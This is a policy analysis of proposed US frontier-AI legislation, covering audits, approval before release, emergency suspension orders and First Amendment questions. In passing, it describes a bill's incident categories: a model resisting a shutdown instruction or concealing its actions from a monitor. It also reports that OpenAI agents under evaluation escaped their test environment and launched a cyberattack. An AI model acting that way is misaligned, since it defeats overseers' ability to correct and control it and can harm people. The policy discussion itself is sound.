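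The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* calls the rulemaking power "narrow". For example, officials may raise the thresholds for computation, revenue and spending but may not lower them, which keeps an ambitious regulator from gradually extending the law to small companies. But the bill also directs officials to consider advances in efficiency, which let developers build equally capable models with less computation and are usually a reason to lower a threshold. If a model trained with 10^25 operations could one day help someone build a biological weapon, only Congress could bring its developer under the law.

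State attorneys general are a check on federal officials who decline to act. Those who opt in receive incident and IVO reports, and can sue a developer for penalties or a court order to comply. The US Attorney General can still take over by filing a federal suit, which blocks new state suits over the same violations and pauses existing ones, unless a court dismisses the federal case without settling the matter. A federal official who wanted to protect a company would therefore have to file a case against it and drag it out, which is more conspicuous than doing nothing.

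These limits apply only to the new powers, so Sections 3 to 5 would not have stopped BIS from sending the June letter or the White House from asking OpenAI to wait. Better information might have made both less likely, but it could also give officials more grounds to intervene under their existing powers.

### What officials could still choose

The IVO's central task is to judge whether a developer achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as enough mitigation for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, given how likely and how large each is, but it gives no numbers. Two honest experts could both read the statute correctly and still disagree about whether better drug discovery outweighs a one-in-ten-thousand chance of a deadly epidemic.

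Much of the power to settle such disagreements would go to the Under Secretary, who must decide whether an IVO's methods are adequate and must revoke its licence if models it verified turn out to fall short. An IVO can keep its licence by showing that it spotted the problem and recommended an adequate fix, which the developer ignored. IVOs therefore have a strong reason to put every concern in writing, and a reason to find out what the Under Secretary considers acceptable before they sign anything. The Secretary of Commerce appoints the Under Secretary without a Senate vote, so a White House with strong views about a particular company could use the IVO's licence to press those views on the IVO.

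Officials can order an extra assessment of a very large developer at any time if they consider it necessary to check earlier findings, see whether the company has made corrections, or monitor a significant change in risk. The bill does not limit how often they may do this or require them to give written reasons. A hostile official could use the power to burden one company, but the company could keep selling its models in the meantime, which is much better for a developer than the June letter.

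Inaction by officials is the larger gap. A very large developer's duty to hire an IVO begins up to a year after the Under Secretary licenses the first IVO available to take on work. Officials have a deadline for writing the licensing rules but none for granting a licence, so if they never grant one, the duty never begins. Under the June draft, the duty would have begun one year after enactment. Even if officials granted the first licence on the day they issued the rules, the first regular IVO report might not be due until about two years after enactment.

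The states' role has a similar weakness. Attorneys general opt in under federal regulations, but the bill says only that the Under Secretary "may" write those regulations. An administration that did not want the states involved could decline to write the regulations and argue that no attorney general had validly opted in. Congress could fix this by letting attorneys general opt in with a letter.

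The new office also has little funding. A LessWrong post makes this complaint in its title, *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*. Sections 3 to 5 let officials charge fees to cover registering developers, but those fees would not pay for judging IVOs or reading their reports. An administration could leave the law largely unenforced by not asking Congress for a budget.

### How far the July bill answers Bullock

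Bullock made his criticisms before the July text came out. He called the June draft the best federal framework yet for frontier AI safety, but opposed passing it unchanged, mainly because it would have displaced too many state laws. He also pointed to weaknesses in its audits and whistleblower protections, and said Trahan's office had signalled it might fix both.

Bullock worried that auditors in Illinois would be captured and end up serving the companies that pay them. When a company chooses and pays its own auditor, he argued, auditors compete to cause the least trouble. He expected federal licensing and conflict-of-interest rules to prevent this. The July bill keeps those protections for IVOs and adds a yearly report by the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, on whether IVOs are truly independent. But the bill also creates an annual audit for large developers,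 by auditors who need no licence. It bars financial ties between auditor and developer, and payment that depends on the result. Its only other requirements for these auditors are "demonstrated competence" and generally accepted methods, almost the same words that Bullock found too vague in the Illinois law, so his objection now applies to this part of the federal bill.

The bill also shields IVOs from lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model they assessed, unless the victim proves by clear and convincing evidence that wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. Freedman wants verifiers to be accountable for real-world outcomes, but under the bill the main penalty for a careless verifier is losing its licence.

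Bullock's point about weak enforcement still holds. He wrote that under the June draft, the government could punish a developer for failing to hire an auditor, but perhaps not for ignoring the auditor's advice. The July bill makes ignoring the advice more embarrassing, since the developer must publish a redacted report, but it still contains no penalty for failing to carry out a recommended correction. The Under Secretary must write rules on when corrective action is mandatory, and could try to use them to fill that gap. Bullock preferred a clear rule in the statute, warning that courts have grown sceptical of agencies that claim large powers based on general wording.

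The penalty list may also contain a drafting error. It includes the subsection that lets state attorneys general opt in, which a developer can hardly violate, but omits the next one, which requires developers and IVOs to keep their records for five years. The June draft did penalize developers for failing to keep records. The omission matters because oversight begins too late without records made at the time and truly independent verification, as *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* (Germer, 2026) argues.

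The July bill drops the June draft's whistleblower protections instead of broadening them. Bullock had objected that the draft protected only employees who reported a violation of federal law, which state laws already covered. It would not have protected an employee who warned the government about a dangerous but legal project. Congress could pass the separate AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Bullock calls the gold standard, alongside the July bill. But Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, found that even that bill could leave out some of the people best placed to notice a danger, including evaluators who test frontier models under contract.

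## The case for requiring approval before release

Supporters of release approval want the government to test a frontier model before anyone outside the company can use it, and to have the power to refuse release. Once a model's weights are on thousands of computers, no one can recall it, whatever a later audit finds. Supporters also doubt that a developer can judge its own model fairly. A company racing its rivals has a commercial reason to accept a doubtful test result, and most of the people a disaster would hurt are not its customers.

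The idea of requiring approval before release predates the June letter. A Senate bill in the 2023–2024 Congress proposed an AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department. Its findings cited testimony that the government might lack the authority to respond to dangerous general-purpose models. Kevin Hassett, the director of Trump's National Economic Council, later called for an "FDA for AI" that would license frontier models, but the administration then walked back his comments.

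The June letter gave supporters a new argument. *What's Worse Than an "FDA for AI"?*, a post in the newsletter Out of Control, opposes the licensing Hassett described but treats the unexplained action against Anthropic as far worse. A reader commented that a real FDA is at least "something you can plan a product around", whereas the government had used a power to recall models without offering any way to get one approved. An approval law could give developers that predictability, but a badly drafted one could also give officials more power over them than the letter did.

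### Amodei's proposal

On June 10, two days before the Commerce Department wrote to Anthropic, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay asking for a government power to block AI models. He called for "mandatory testing by a qualified third party", according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and AI that automates research and development. Government agencies or authorized private organizations could do the testing, according to Tech Newsday's *Anthropic says government should be able to halt catastrophic AI deployments*. The government could then "block or deter" the release of a model that presented unacceptable risks. Amodei wanted to limit this power to those four kinds of risk and add safeguards against political favouritism and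 arbitrary decisions.

Amodei modeled his proposal on the Federal Aviation Administration, which inspects aircraft designs before they carry passengers. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes the framework that Anthropic published with the essay. The framework would apply to developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. The FRONTIER Act's compute threshold is ten times higher, and its definition of a large developer excludes laboratories that spend heavily but sell nothing, which Anthropic's framework would cover.

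Anthropic had good reason to worry about favouritism after the Defense Department labelled it a supply chain risk. Outside testing would help, because an official who wanted to punish a company would need an assessor's findings to support the decision. But Amodei wrote that the government should decide "in light of" the assessment, which doesn't require it to follow the assessment. An official could still block a model that received a favourable report unless the statute ruled that out.

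Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of seeking strict rules to lock in its dominance. Sacks had already accused it of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". The thresholds weaken that charge because they exempt small companies, and Anthropic's own models would be among the first that could be refused approval. But they don't fully answer it, because a company that has been through three reviews knows the officials and the paperwork better than a rival that has just crossed the threshold.

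Axios also judged that the proposal went far beyond anything Washington was seriously considering, but by September senators were negotiating a power to block models.

### What the bills would let officials do

Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the best-known Senate bill in September 2025. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938) would create a testing program in the Energy Department for any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers would have to take part and, on request, hand over materials the program needs, which could include the model's code, weights and training data. No one could deploy such a model without complying. Violators would face a fine of at least $1 million a day, with no maximum.

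The department would give the developer a report on the risks it found, but the bill sets no pass mark. On a plain reading, a model could do very badly in the tests and go on sale the next day. Senator Josh Hawley's office accordingly presented the bill as a transparency measure in *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025). *Review* (2025), a post on the blog Chemical Facility Security News, agrees that, on its face, the bill gives the department no power to regulate. But the post calls the duty to provide information, backed by the bill's penalty, "a de facto regulatory scheme" that would be certain to grow into active regulation.

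The bill itself moves toward requiring approval before release. Within 360 days, the Secretary of Energy must send Congress a plan for permanent oversight that includes licensing requirements. The program must also develop options for dealing with superintelligence, "including potential nationalization". The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

On September 18, 2026, Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, proposed the American AI Security Act. The bill would give the National Security Agency full access to powerful models before release, according to *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026). The agency would look for ways a model could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. Mills describes the review as mandatory but reports no standard for refusing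 a model, no deadline and no appeal. The right to inspect a model would not necessarily let the agency block its release.

A bill under negotiation in the Senate would go further by letting the government block models it judged unsafe, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), which draws on a Reuters report. The senators working on it were John Thune, the majority leader; Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee; and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. The bill would also impose a duty of care on developers, requiring them to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. A company could challenge a refusal in federal court. By mid-September, the senators had published no text and were still arguing about how much power the government should have and who should run the tests. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government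 experts on testing.

The AI Kill Switch Act works after release. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it on July 23 as H.R. 9917 in the U.S. Congress. The U.S. Congress' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to suspend or shut down a model once a "covered incident" has occurred. One such incident is unintended conduct by a model that kills at least ten people or does $100 million in damage. Others are a model's interference with a lawful instruction to shut down, its concealment of its actions from a monitor, and a loss of control. (The FRONTIER Act has emergency orders of its own.)

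| | Hawley-Blumenthal bill | American AI Security Act, as reported | Senate draft, as reported | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Deploying a model trained with over 10^26 operations | Releasing one of the most powerful models | Releasing one of the most advanced models | An incident involving a model with over $100 million in computing costs, from a company earning at least $500 million from it |
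| Decider | Secretary of Energy | National Security Agency tests; power to refuse not reported | Under negotiation | Secretary of Homeland Security |
| Standard | Taking part in the program; no pass mark | Not reported | The model is "unsafe"; details under negotiation | An incident has occurred, and the order is proportionate to it |
| Deadline for officials | None | Not reported | Not reported | None for lifting an order; five days to answer a request to reconsider |
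| If officials are silent | Unclear | Not reported | Not reported | A model stays available until there is an order; an unanswered request to reconsider counts as denied |
| Appeal | None in the bill | Not reported | Federal court | Request within 48 hours; federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days |

The Kill Switch Act gives a company the clearest appeal, but it defines "loss of control" loosely, to include any case in which a model, outside structured testing, pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. Chatbots behave oddly every day, so a hostile official could find a qualifying incident at almost any large company. The company's main protection would then be the requirement that the response be proportionate. Homeland Security would also redefine covered companies and covered models every year by its own rule. Hawley and Blumenthal would let the Energy Secretary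 propose a new definition of a covered model, but it would take effect only if Congress passed a resolution approving it.

The bill's exclusion for testing could instead leave the government with too little power. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) reported that the sponsors unveiled the bill days after OpenAI disclosed its agents' cyberattack. The agents were being evaluated at the time, so if the bill had been law, OpenAI could have argued that the attack happened during structured testing and that Homeland Security had no power to act. The government would probably have had the better argument, since the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment and the agents had left theirs, but Congress could remove the doubt by adding a sentence to the bill.

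The two bills also differ in what they cover before a product launch. Under the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, a company becomes a covered developer as soon as it takes steps to start a training run, so the Energy Department could examine a model that the company uses only internally. But the ban on deployment applies only when someone outside the company gets access, so a developer could comply fully and still run a dangerous model for its own research for years.

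### How an approval power can widen discretion

When companies may release models by default, an official who wants to stop a release has to act, as BIS did in June. The official must find legal authority, sign a letter and take the criticism. If release requires permission, the same official can stop it by not deciding on the application. The company can ask a court to order a decision that an agency has unreasonably delayed, but judges tend to be patient with agencies that cite a heavy workload, and a model may be out of date within months.

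A pending application also gives the government leverage over the developer. If Anthropic had needed approval for a new model in February, during its contract dispute with the Pentagon, officials could have pressured the company by slowing the review, without making a threat. Anthropic could not easily have proved that the delay was connected to the dispute. Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) warns that gated releases could concentrate power in a few companies and US agencies, and draw money and attention away from repairing the weak computer systems that make AI-enabled attacks so dangerous.

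Under a rule often known as deemed approval, the developer may release the model once a deadline passes, so the government cannot block it by delay. Merger law works similarly. Companies planning a large merger notify the government and wait, usually for 30 days, and may then complete the deal unless officials have asked for more information or gone to court. OpenAI proposed a comparable rule for AI in June 2026. Its blueprint, which Khan (2026) examined in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, would make evaluation by CAISI mandatory but give CAISI no power to block a model. The developer could release the model once the deadline had passed.

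Drug regulation shows what can go wrong without an approval requirement. Under a 1938 law, a new drug could go on sale 60 days after the manufacturer applied, unless the FDA objected. When a company applied to sell thalidomide in 1960, the reviewer, Frances Kelsey, did not have the evidence to prove it dangerous. She kept finding the application incomplete, which restarted the 60 days each time, until doctors abroad linked the drug to severe birth defects in thousands of babies. Congress responded in 1962 by requiring the FDA to approve every new drug before it could be sold.

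Supporters of strict licensing can fairly cite the thalidomide case, because automatic approval would have let the drug through if a less stubborn reviewer had handled the file. The case also shows that a deadline may not restrain officials. Kelsey made good use of her power to restart the clock, but an official with worse motives could abuse it. To prevent that, a statute would have to list the documents that make an application complete and limit how often officials can ask for more. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill lets the Energy Department keep asking for anything "necessary to carry out the program".

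Published criteria would limit the reasons for a refusal. A statute could state the danger that justifies blocking a model, such as giving a novice substantial help with making a biological weapon, while officials kept the test questions secret. Criteria that are too broad give little protection. The Hawley-Blumenthal definition of an "adverse AI incident" includes a significant erosion of healthy labour markets. That is harmless as a research topic, but if Congress later made it a ground for refusal, officials could block almost any model that was good at office work.

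Written reasons make favouritism easier to detect, because a company can compare the findings against its model with the findings on a rival's. The reasons have to reach the company quickly. The Kill Switch Act requires a report to Congress on each order, but it sets no deadline for the report and does not require officials to send the company their reasons.

Choosing a neutral decider is harder. The National Security Agency has the best hackers in the government and its own uses for a model that finds security flaws, so it might want to restrict access to such a model. The Energy Department's laboratories know much about nuclear weapons but less about how companies protect a chatbot from misuse. A private assessor needs clients, as critics of the audit bills have noted. Congress could at least have one body test the model and an official elsewhere decide, in writing, whether the results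 meet the published standard. That official would still answer to the President, but a White House that wanted a different result would have to overrule a test report, and the testers could later describe that report to Congress.

### Whether a model is speech

The First Amendment bars Congress from making laws "abridging the freedom of speech". Its protection is strongest against prior restraints, which are government orders or licensing rules that stop speech before it happens rather than punish it afterwards. Judges presume that prior restraints are unconstitutional, and in 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War. But the government has sometimes won in lower courts. In 1979 a federal judge in Wisconsin temporarily barred the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb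 works, and the government dropped the case after others published similar information.

Whether these rules apply to a model depends partly on what its release communicates. Weights are a weak candidate for speech, because no one learns an idea by reading billions of numbers. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that programmers use source code to express ideas to one another, while weights function mainly as instructions for a machine. An essay in Lawfare argues instead that language models have a claim to be "pure speech" themselves, because developers make them out of human expression and they in turn model expression. A court that agreed would apply strict scrutiny, under which the government must prove that it has a compelling interest and has chosen the least restrictive way to serve it.

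The free speech claim for a model's outputs is better. Barthold (2026), in *AI + 1A*, a paper for the think tank TechFreedom, relies on two lines of Supreme Court cases. One protects the right to receive information, whatever its source, so it doesn't matter that a chatbot has no rights of its own. The other protects editorial choices. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Court treated a social media company's decisions about which posts to show as expression. Barthold compares these decisions with a developer's choices of training data and guardrails.

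Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* answers the editorial argument by noting that ChatGPT may call Paul the best Beatle even if the user and everyone at OpenAI disagree, so it is odd to treat the answer as OpenAI's message. Justice Amy Coney Barrett raised a related doubt in the *Moody* case, asking whether a company still expresses itself when it leaves the choices to an AI tool. But neither point defeats the right to receive information, because readers can learn from text even if nobody intended its message.

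That right may also affect who can sue. After the June letter, Dean Ball asked in a post, quoted in thezvi's *The Once And Future Fable #5*, who outside the AI companies would have standing, the legal right to bring such a case. On Barthold's theory, customers who lost access to a model might have standing even if the developer chose not to sue so that it could stay on good terms with the government. That could matter a great deal, because Anthropic negotiated its way out of the June restrictions and OpenAI complied with a request.

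Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, take a position between the two camps. They think the First Amendment probably does not protect weights but does protect the text that people produce with a model. They also classify limits on open release, or on access to a model over the internet, as an administrative prior restraint. If they are right, the government could lose a case even after persuading the court that weights are not protected.

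The government's power to punish AI companies has few clear limits, which puts protected expression at risk, according to *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* (Londono, 2026). This is a practical concern even if judges never treat a model as speech. An official who can delay a model's release because of its hacking skills can also tell the company that the model's answers about the President are a problem.

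### Film censors and encryption

The Supreme Court has allowed governments to review some speech in advance, on strict conditions. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), Ronald Freedman, a Baltimore cinema owner, had been convicted of showing a film without first submitting it to the state's board of censors. Maryland conceded that the board would have approved the film, but the Court overturned his conviction because the procedure gave film-makers too little protection. The justices reasoned that because "the censor's business is to censor", a board will tend to value free expression less than a court would.

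The Court required three safeguards. Within a short, fixed period, the censor must either grant a licence or go to court to stop the film. The censor, not the film-maker, must prove that the law permits the ban. The court must decide promptly, and any restraint before its decision may last only as long as needed to preserve the status quo.

Thirty years later, judges applied these rules to export regulations on software, the same kind of regulations that BIS appears to have used against Anthropic. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written, and the government told him he needed an export licence. In 1999 a panel of the federal appeals court in San Francisco ruled for him, two to one. It found that source code was expression and that the licensing rules lacked the *Freedman* safeguards. The rules gave officials almost unlimited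 discretion, and applicants had no meaningful way to get a court to review the final decision. Officials had 90 days to decide an application or refer it to the President, who had no deadline.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, brought a similar case. The Commerce Department had told him he could export a printed chapter of his textbook containing encryption code without a licence, but would need one to export it electronically. In 2000 another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. But it added that judges must consider what code does, and that national security can outweigh the interest in publishing it. The court sent the case back to the trial court without deciding whether the export rules were valid.

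Opponents of release approval often overestimate how much these cases help them. The Ninth Circuit withdrew the panel's decision in Bernstein so that the full court could rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing, so the panel's ruling is not binding. The panel also declined to decide whether its reasoning covered object code, the version of a program that a machine runs. Weights resemble object code more than source code, as Rozenshtein's argument implies. Still, nearly all of the panel's criticisms of the licensing procedure would apply to an AI approval system with no deadline and no judicial review.

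In *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, Thorlin (2026) concludes that a series of Supreme Court rulings has left the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) thinks it unclear whether weights are speech but would build First Amendment protections into any licensing system either way. That advice is sensible because the protections would take the government some time and work, while a law without them could be struck down just when officials were trying to stop a dangerous model.

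### The Hawley-Blumenthal bill under the *Freedman* test

Suppose a company trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations and wants to publish the weights. It joins the Energy Department's program and hands over the code and the weights. The department then asks for all the training data. The company replies that it has licensed some of the data from publishers and that the testers don't need it, and they argue for three months.

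The bill sets no deadline for the department to finish, so it fails the requirement of a short, fixed time. The department also never has to go to court to prevent the release. If the company publishes the weights during the dispute and a judge later decides that the data was "necessary", the company owes at least $90 million for the first 90 days, which is enough to make most companies wait. The department has to show only that the company failed to cooperate, not that the model is dangerous. The bill also provides no prompt hearing. The company could sue under the APA, but it would have to identify a decision to challenge, and a request for more documents may not count as one.

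If *Freedman* applies, the Hawley-Blumenthal bill fails on every point. The government's best reply is that the bill regulates a powerful product, regardless of what anyone uses it to say. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Supreme Court held that a city could require permits for large gatherings in a park without the full *Freedman* procedure, because the permit rules had nothing to do with the content of speech. But even those rules needed adequate standards to guide officials and allow effective judicial review. The bill does not define what it means to "participate in the program", so it might fail this easier test too.

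The Kill Switch Act does better because it gives Homeland Security five days to reconsider an order, after which a company can treat silence as a refusal. The company can also go straight to a federal appeals court. But the order stays in force throughout and has no expiry date, and the company has to sue to challenge it. The Senate draft, as reported, also leaves it to the company to sue, whereas *Freedman* would require the government to bring the case.

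A few changes would bring the Hawley-Blumenthal bill close to the standard. Congress could give the Energy Department 30 days from when the developer files a fixed list of materials. That is the period in the June order, and even Sacks accepted it. If the tests showed that the model crossed a published danger threshold, the department would have to ask a court within those 30 days to block the release, and would have to prove its case. The court could hold the model back for perhaps another two weeks while it heard the evidence in private. If the government missed either deadline, the developer could release the model. These changes would not settle how closely a judge would examine the government's national security claims.

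Prior approval is most useful for open models. Releasing weights is irreversible, so a short delay to preserve the status quo has an obvious purpose. Releasing weights also resembles ordinary publication more than other kinds of release do, so a court is most likely to insist on safeguards there. The case for prior approval is weaker when a model stays on its developer's servers, because officials can still order it offline. But taking it offline cannot undo a cyberattack or retrieve weapon instructions that someone has already copied.

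No American approval law would stop a foreign company from publishing weights abroad. Gottheimer, who seems to have seen this problem, introduced a companion bill, the China FIREWALL Act, that would bar federal agencies from using Chinese open-weight models. That would protect government systems, but attackers could still download the models.

Neither the Hawley-Blumenthal bill nor the Kill Switch Act amends the export-control statute or makes its own procedure exclusive, so a developer that passed every Energy Department test could still get an is-informed letter from BIS.

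## The case for a single emergency procedure that binds the President

Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July, would forbid such a letter if officials sent it because they thought a model was about to cause a catastrophe. The section would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a dangerous model by emergency order, subject to deadlines and a requirement to give written reasons. It would bar every other federal official from restricting a model on that ground. Developers would not need permission to release anything.

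Through section 8, Congress would let the government stop a company from training a model or using one inside its own offices, which no current statute plainly allows. In return, the President would lose the freedom to act under whichever older law seems closest. A law with no emergency power would be easier to present as a limit, but it would be harder to make the President obey it. A President who believed that thousands of people were about to die would probably act anyway, and government lawyers would look for a statute to justify it afterwards.

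Few commentators have examined section 8 closely. King, in *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, calls its emergency power unique. The AI Kill Switch Act would also let an official shut down a model, but it would not make its procedure exclusive. *Congress moves at tech pace* suggests that Congress may be trying to take back some control from the executive branch, and says the due process in section 8 "looks real". The deadlines and written reasons support that assessment, but it is too generous about the role of the courts.

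### What the Secretary must find

The Secretary must find that a company's development, deployment or internal use of a model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill's usual threshold applies (more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage), so a cyberattack that did $900 million in damage and hurt nobody would not count.

The word "imminent" ought to limit the power further, but the bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". This covers any catastrophic risk that exists now, even if the harm would come years later. A model that might help someone release a virus three years from now poses a risk today, so the risk is "present". On a literal reading, every model that poses a catastrophic risk poses an imminent one. A judge might insist on the ordinary meaning of "imminent", but courts usually follow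 a statute's own definitions.

The Secretary must put the finding in writing, with the supporting facts and main reasons. If the Secretary has published methods for assessing such risks, the finding must also include a technical assessment that applies them. But the bill doesn't require the Secretary to publish methods, so a Secretary who publishes none never has to prepare an assessment. The Secretary must consult the new Under Secretary for AI Security but can ignore the advice, and the Under Secretary would owe the job entirely to the Secretary.

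*The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* notes that some of the bill's cross-references are broken. One of them affects the emergency power, which applies only to a "frontier developer". The definition of that term relies on a computing threshold in "subsection (l)" of section 2, but the definitions in section 2 are numbered, not lettered, so that subsection doesn't exist. The drafters probably meant paragraph 12, since "l" is the twelfth letter, and a judge would probably read it that way. A company's lawyers could still raise the mistake on the first day of an emergency.

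### What an order can do

An emergency order must identify the developer and the model, describe the source of the danger, list the restrictions and set a timetable for compliance. It must also state the conditions under which the Secretary will lift it. If the developer could remove the danger by changing something, the order must describe the change. An order against Anthropic would therefore have included the criteria for restoring access, which the House members asked about.

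The Secretary can limit the restrictions to particular users, uses or means of access, or apply them only while a particular safeguard is missing. Commerce's directive shut out every foreign national. Commerce could instead have told Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 only until a filter blocked the reported jailbreak, or have left the model available to customers whose identity Anthropic had already checked.

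Unless the Secretary provides otherwise, an order also covers modified versions of the model it names and any later model trained in substantial part on that model's outputs. Developers often use one model to produce training data for the next, so an order against Fable 5 could have covered its successor without any finding that the successor was dangerous.

The order takes effect when the company receives it. It binds the company, its affiliates and anyone who knowingly acts together with them. It does not bind anyone else who has already downloaded a model's weights, so Commerce could stop a developer from distributing an open model but could not recall existing copies.

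### From a provisional order to a final one

The Secretary can issue a provisional order before making the full finding, based on a "preliminary determination" that the risk exists. The company must normally first get notice, a chance to fix the problem and a chance to be heard. If the danger is too imminent for that, the Secretary must explain why in writing, serve the explanation with the order, and give the company a chance to fix the problem promptly afterwards.

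After receiving a provisional order, the company has 10 days to request a hearing. The Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request. The order lapses 45 days after service or seven days after the hearing decision, whichever comes first. A company that requests a hearing on day 1 must get a decision by day 31, so the order lapses by day 38. A company that waits until day 10 may remain under the order for the full 45 days.

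To keep the restriction in place, the Secretary must issue a final order while the provisional one is still in force. The final order requires the full written finding, and the Secretary can issue it only after deciding the company's hearing request or after the 10 days pass without one. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it for up to 90 days at a time by making a new finding.

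Under these rules, delay hurts the government, unlike in an approval system with no deadline. If the Secretary never decides the hearing request, the Secretary cannot issue a final order, and the provisional order lapses on day 45. The Secretary cannot then issue another provisional order on the same facts.

The Secretary must lift an order early if the company meets the stated conditions or the risk is no longer imminent. The company can apply to have the order lifted at any time, and the Secretary must decide within 14 days and give written reasons. Since the hearing can take 30 days, applying is the faster way to get an explanation.

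### The June letter on the same clock

The table sets the steps of section 8 beside the dates of the Anthropic episode, treating the June 12 letter as a provisional order.

| Day | Step under section 8 | Date | What happened in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Company receives the order, which takes effect at once | June 12 | Commerce's letter reached Anthropic |
| 3 | Four congressional committees must have a copy | June 15 | No public explanation; House members wrote to ask for one on June 18 |
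| 10 | Last day to request a hearing | June 22 | Both models remained offline |
| 14 | | June 26 | Government approved Mythos 5 for some US organizations |
| 18 | | June 30 | Government lifted the controls |
| 19 | | July 1 | Anthropic restored both models |
| 40 | Hearing decision due, if the company asked on day 10 | July 22 | |
| 45 | Provisional order lapses unless a final order has replaced it | July 27 | |
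| About 135 | A final order issued at the last moment lapses unless renewed | About October 25 | |

Section 8 would have changed the start of the episode most. If Sacks was right that officials asked Anthropic to fix or withdraw Fable 5, that request might have counted as the required notice. If Anthropic received no such request, the Secretary would have had to explain in writing why there was no time to make one. Either way, there would have been a document about the disputed events before 5:21 p.m.

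The Secretary would also have needed to determine that the jailbreak created a catastrophic risk. The public evidence falls well short of showing this. But officials may have had other evidence, and nobody outside the department could have tested the determination quickly. If Anthropic had requested a hearing on June 13, the decision would not have been due until July 13, almost two weeks after the models returned. An application filed the same day to lift the order would have required an answer by June 27.

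Section 8 bars courts from reviewing a provisional order until the Secretary has issued a final one. The June restrictions ended on day 18, so there would have been no final order, and Anthropic could not have had a court decide whether the provisional order was lawful or whether the evidence justified it. A Secretary who wanted to avoid review could restrict a model for six weeks and then let the order lapse.

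### Hearings, courts and penalties

At the hearing, the Secretary must show that "adequate evidence" supports the order. The bill doesn't define that phrase, but federal contracting rules, which let agencies suspend a contractor on adequate evidence, define it as enough information to support a reasonable belief. This is a weaker test than in an ordinary civil case, where the party with the burden of proof must show that its claim is more likely true than not.

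The company gets to see all the information the Secretary relied on. The bill makes no exception for classified material, which is generous to developers but may not be workable. Officials might leave their best evidence out of the order rather than show it to engineers without security clearance.

The larger problem is that the Secretary issues the order, chooses the hearing officer, decides the hearing, and then decides whether to issue, renew or lift a final order. The bill requires the Secretary to decide the hearing before issuing a final order, but it does not require that decision to support the order. A final order that contradicted the hearing decision would be hard to defend in court, but the company would have to obey it while the case went on.

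Once an order is final, the company can sue in the federal district court in Washington, D.C. The court must set a schedule within 10 days and move as fast as it can, but the bill sets no deadline for its ruling. Either side can appeal within 30 days of the judgment. The judge can set the order aside if it is arbitrary, capricious or otherwise unlawful, a standard also found in the APA. But the judge cannot pause the order without first deciding that it is unlawful, whereas courts can usually grant a temporary pause to a company that will probably win and would suffer serious harm in the meantime.

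The ban on early review has a narrow exception for constitutional claims. It covers a claim that section 8 itself, or the Secretary's structure or authority under the bill, is unconstitutional. It does not mention a claim that the Secretary used a valid power to punish a company for its speech. Anthropic might have wanted to bring that claim in June, given its dispute with the Pentagon. A judge might hear it anyway, because courts are reluctant to read a statute as barring all judicial review of a constitutional claim. The summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office mentions review by the courts in Washington but leaves out the wait for a final order.

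If *Freedman* applied, section 8 would do better than the Hawley-Blumenthal bill because it has short deadlines and puts the burden of proof on the government. Section 8 would still fail on an important point, because it leaves the company to file the lawsuit.

The penalties would deter most companies from disobeying an order. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $10 million a day, and anyone who wilfully violates an order faces up to 10 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million. A company that ignored a mistaken provisional order for 10 days could owe $100 million, and the judge hearing the government's claim could not consider whether the order was mistaken. The Supreme Court accepted a similar arrangement for wartime price controls in *Yakus v. United States* (1944), but the businesses in that case had already had a chance to challenge the price rules in a special court.

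### Who finds out

The Secretary must send a copy of any emergency order, with the reasons for it, to four committees within three days of issuing it: Senate Commerce, House Energy and Commerce, and the Judiciary Committee of each chamber. The material must be unclassified as far as possible, with a classified annex if necessary. House Foreign Affairs, the committee that questioned Kessler in July, is not on the list. The Secretary must also notify the four committees within seven days of an order ending and report to them twice a year on how the power has worked.

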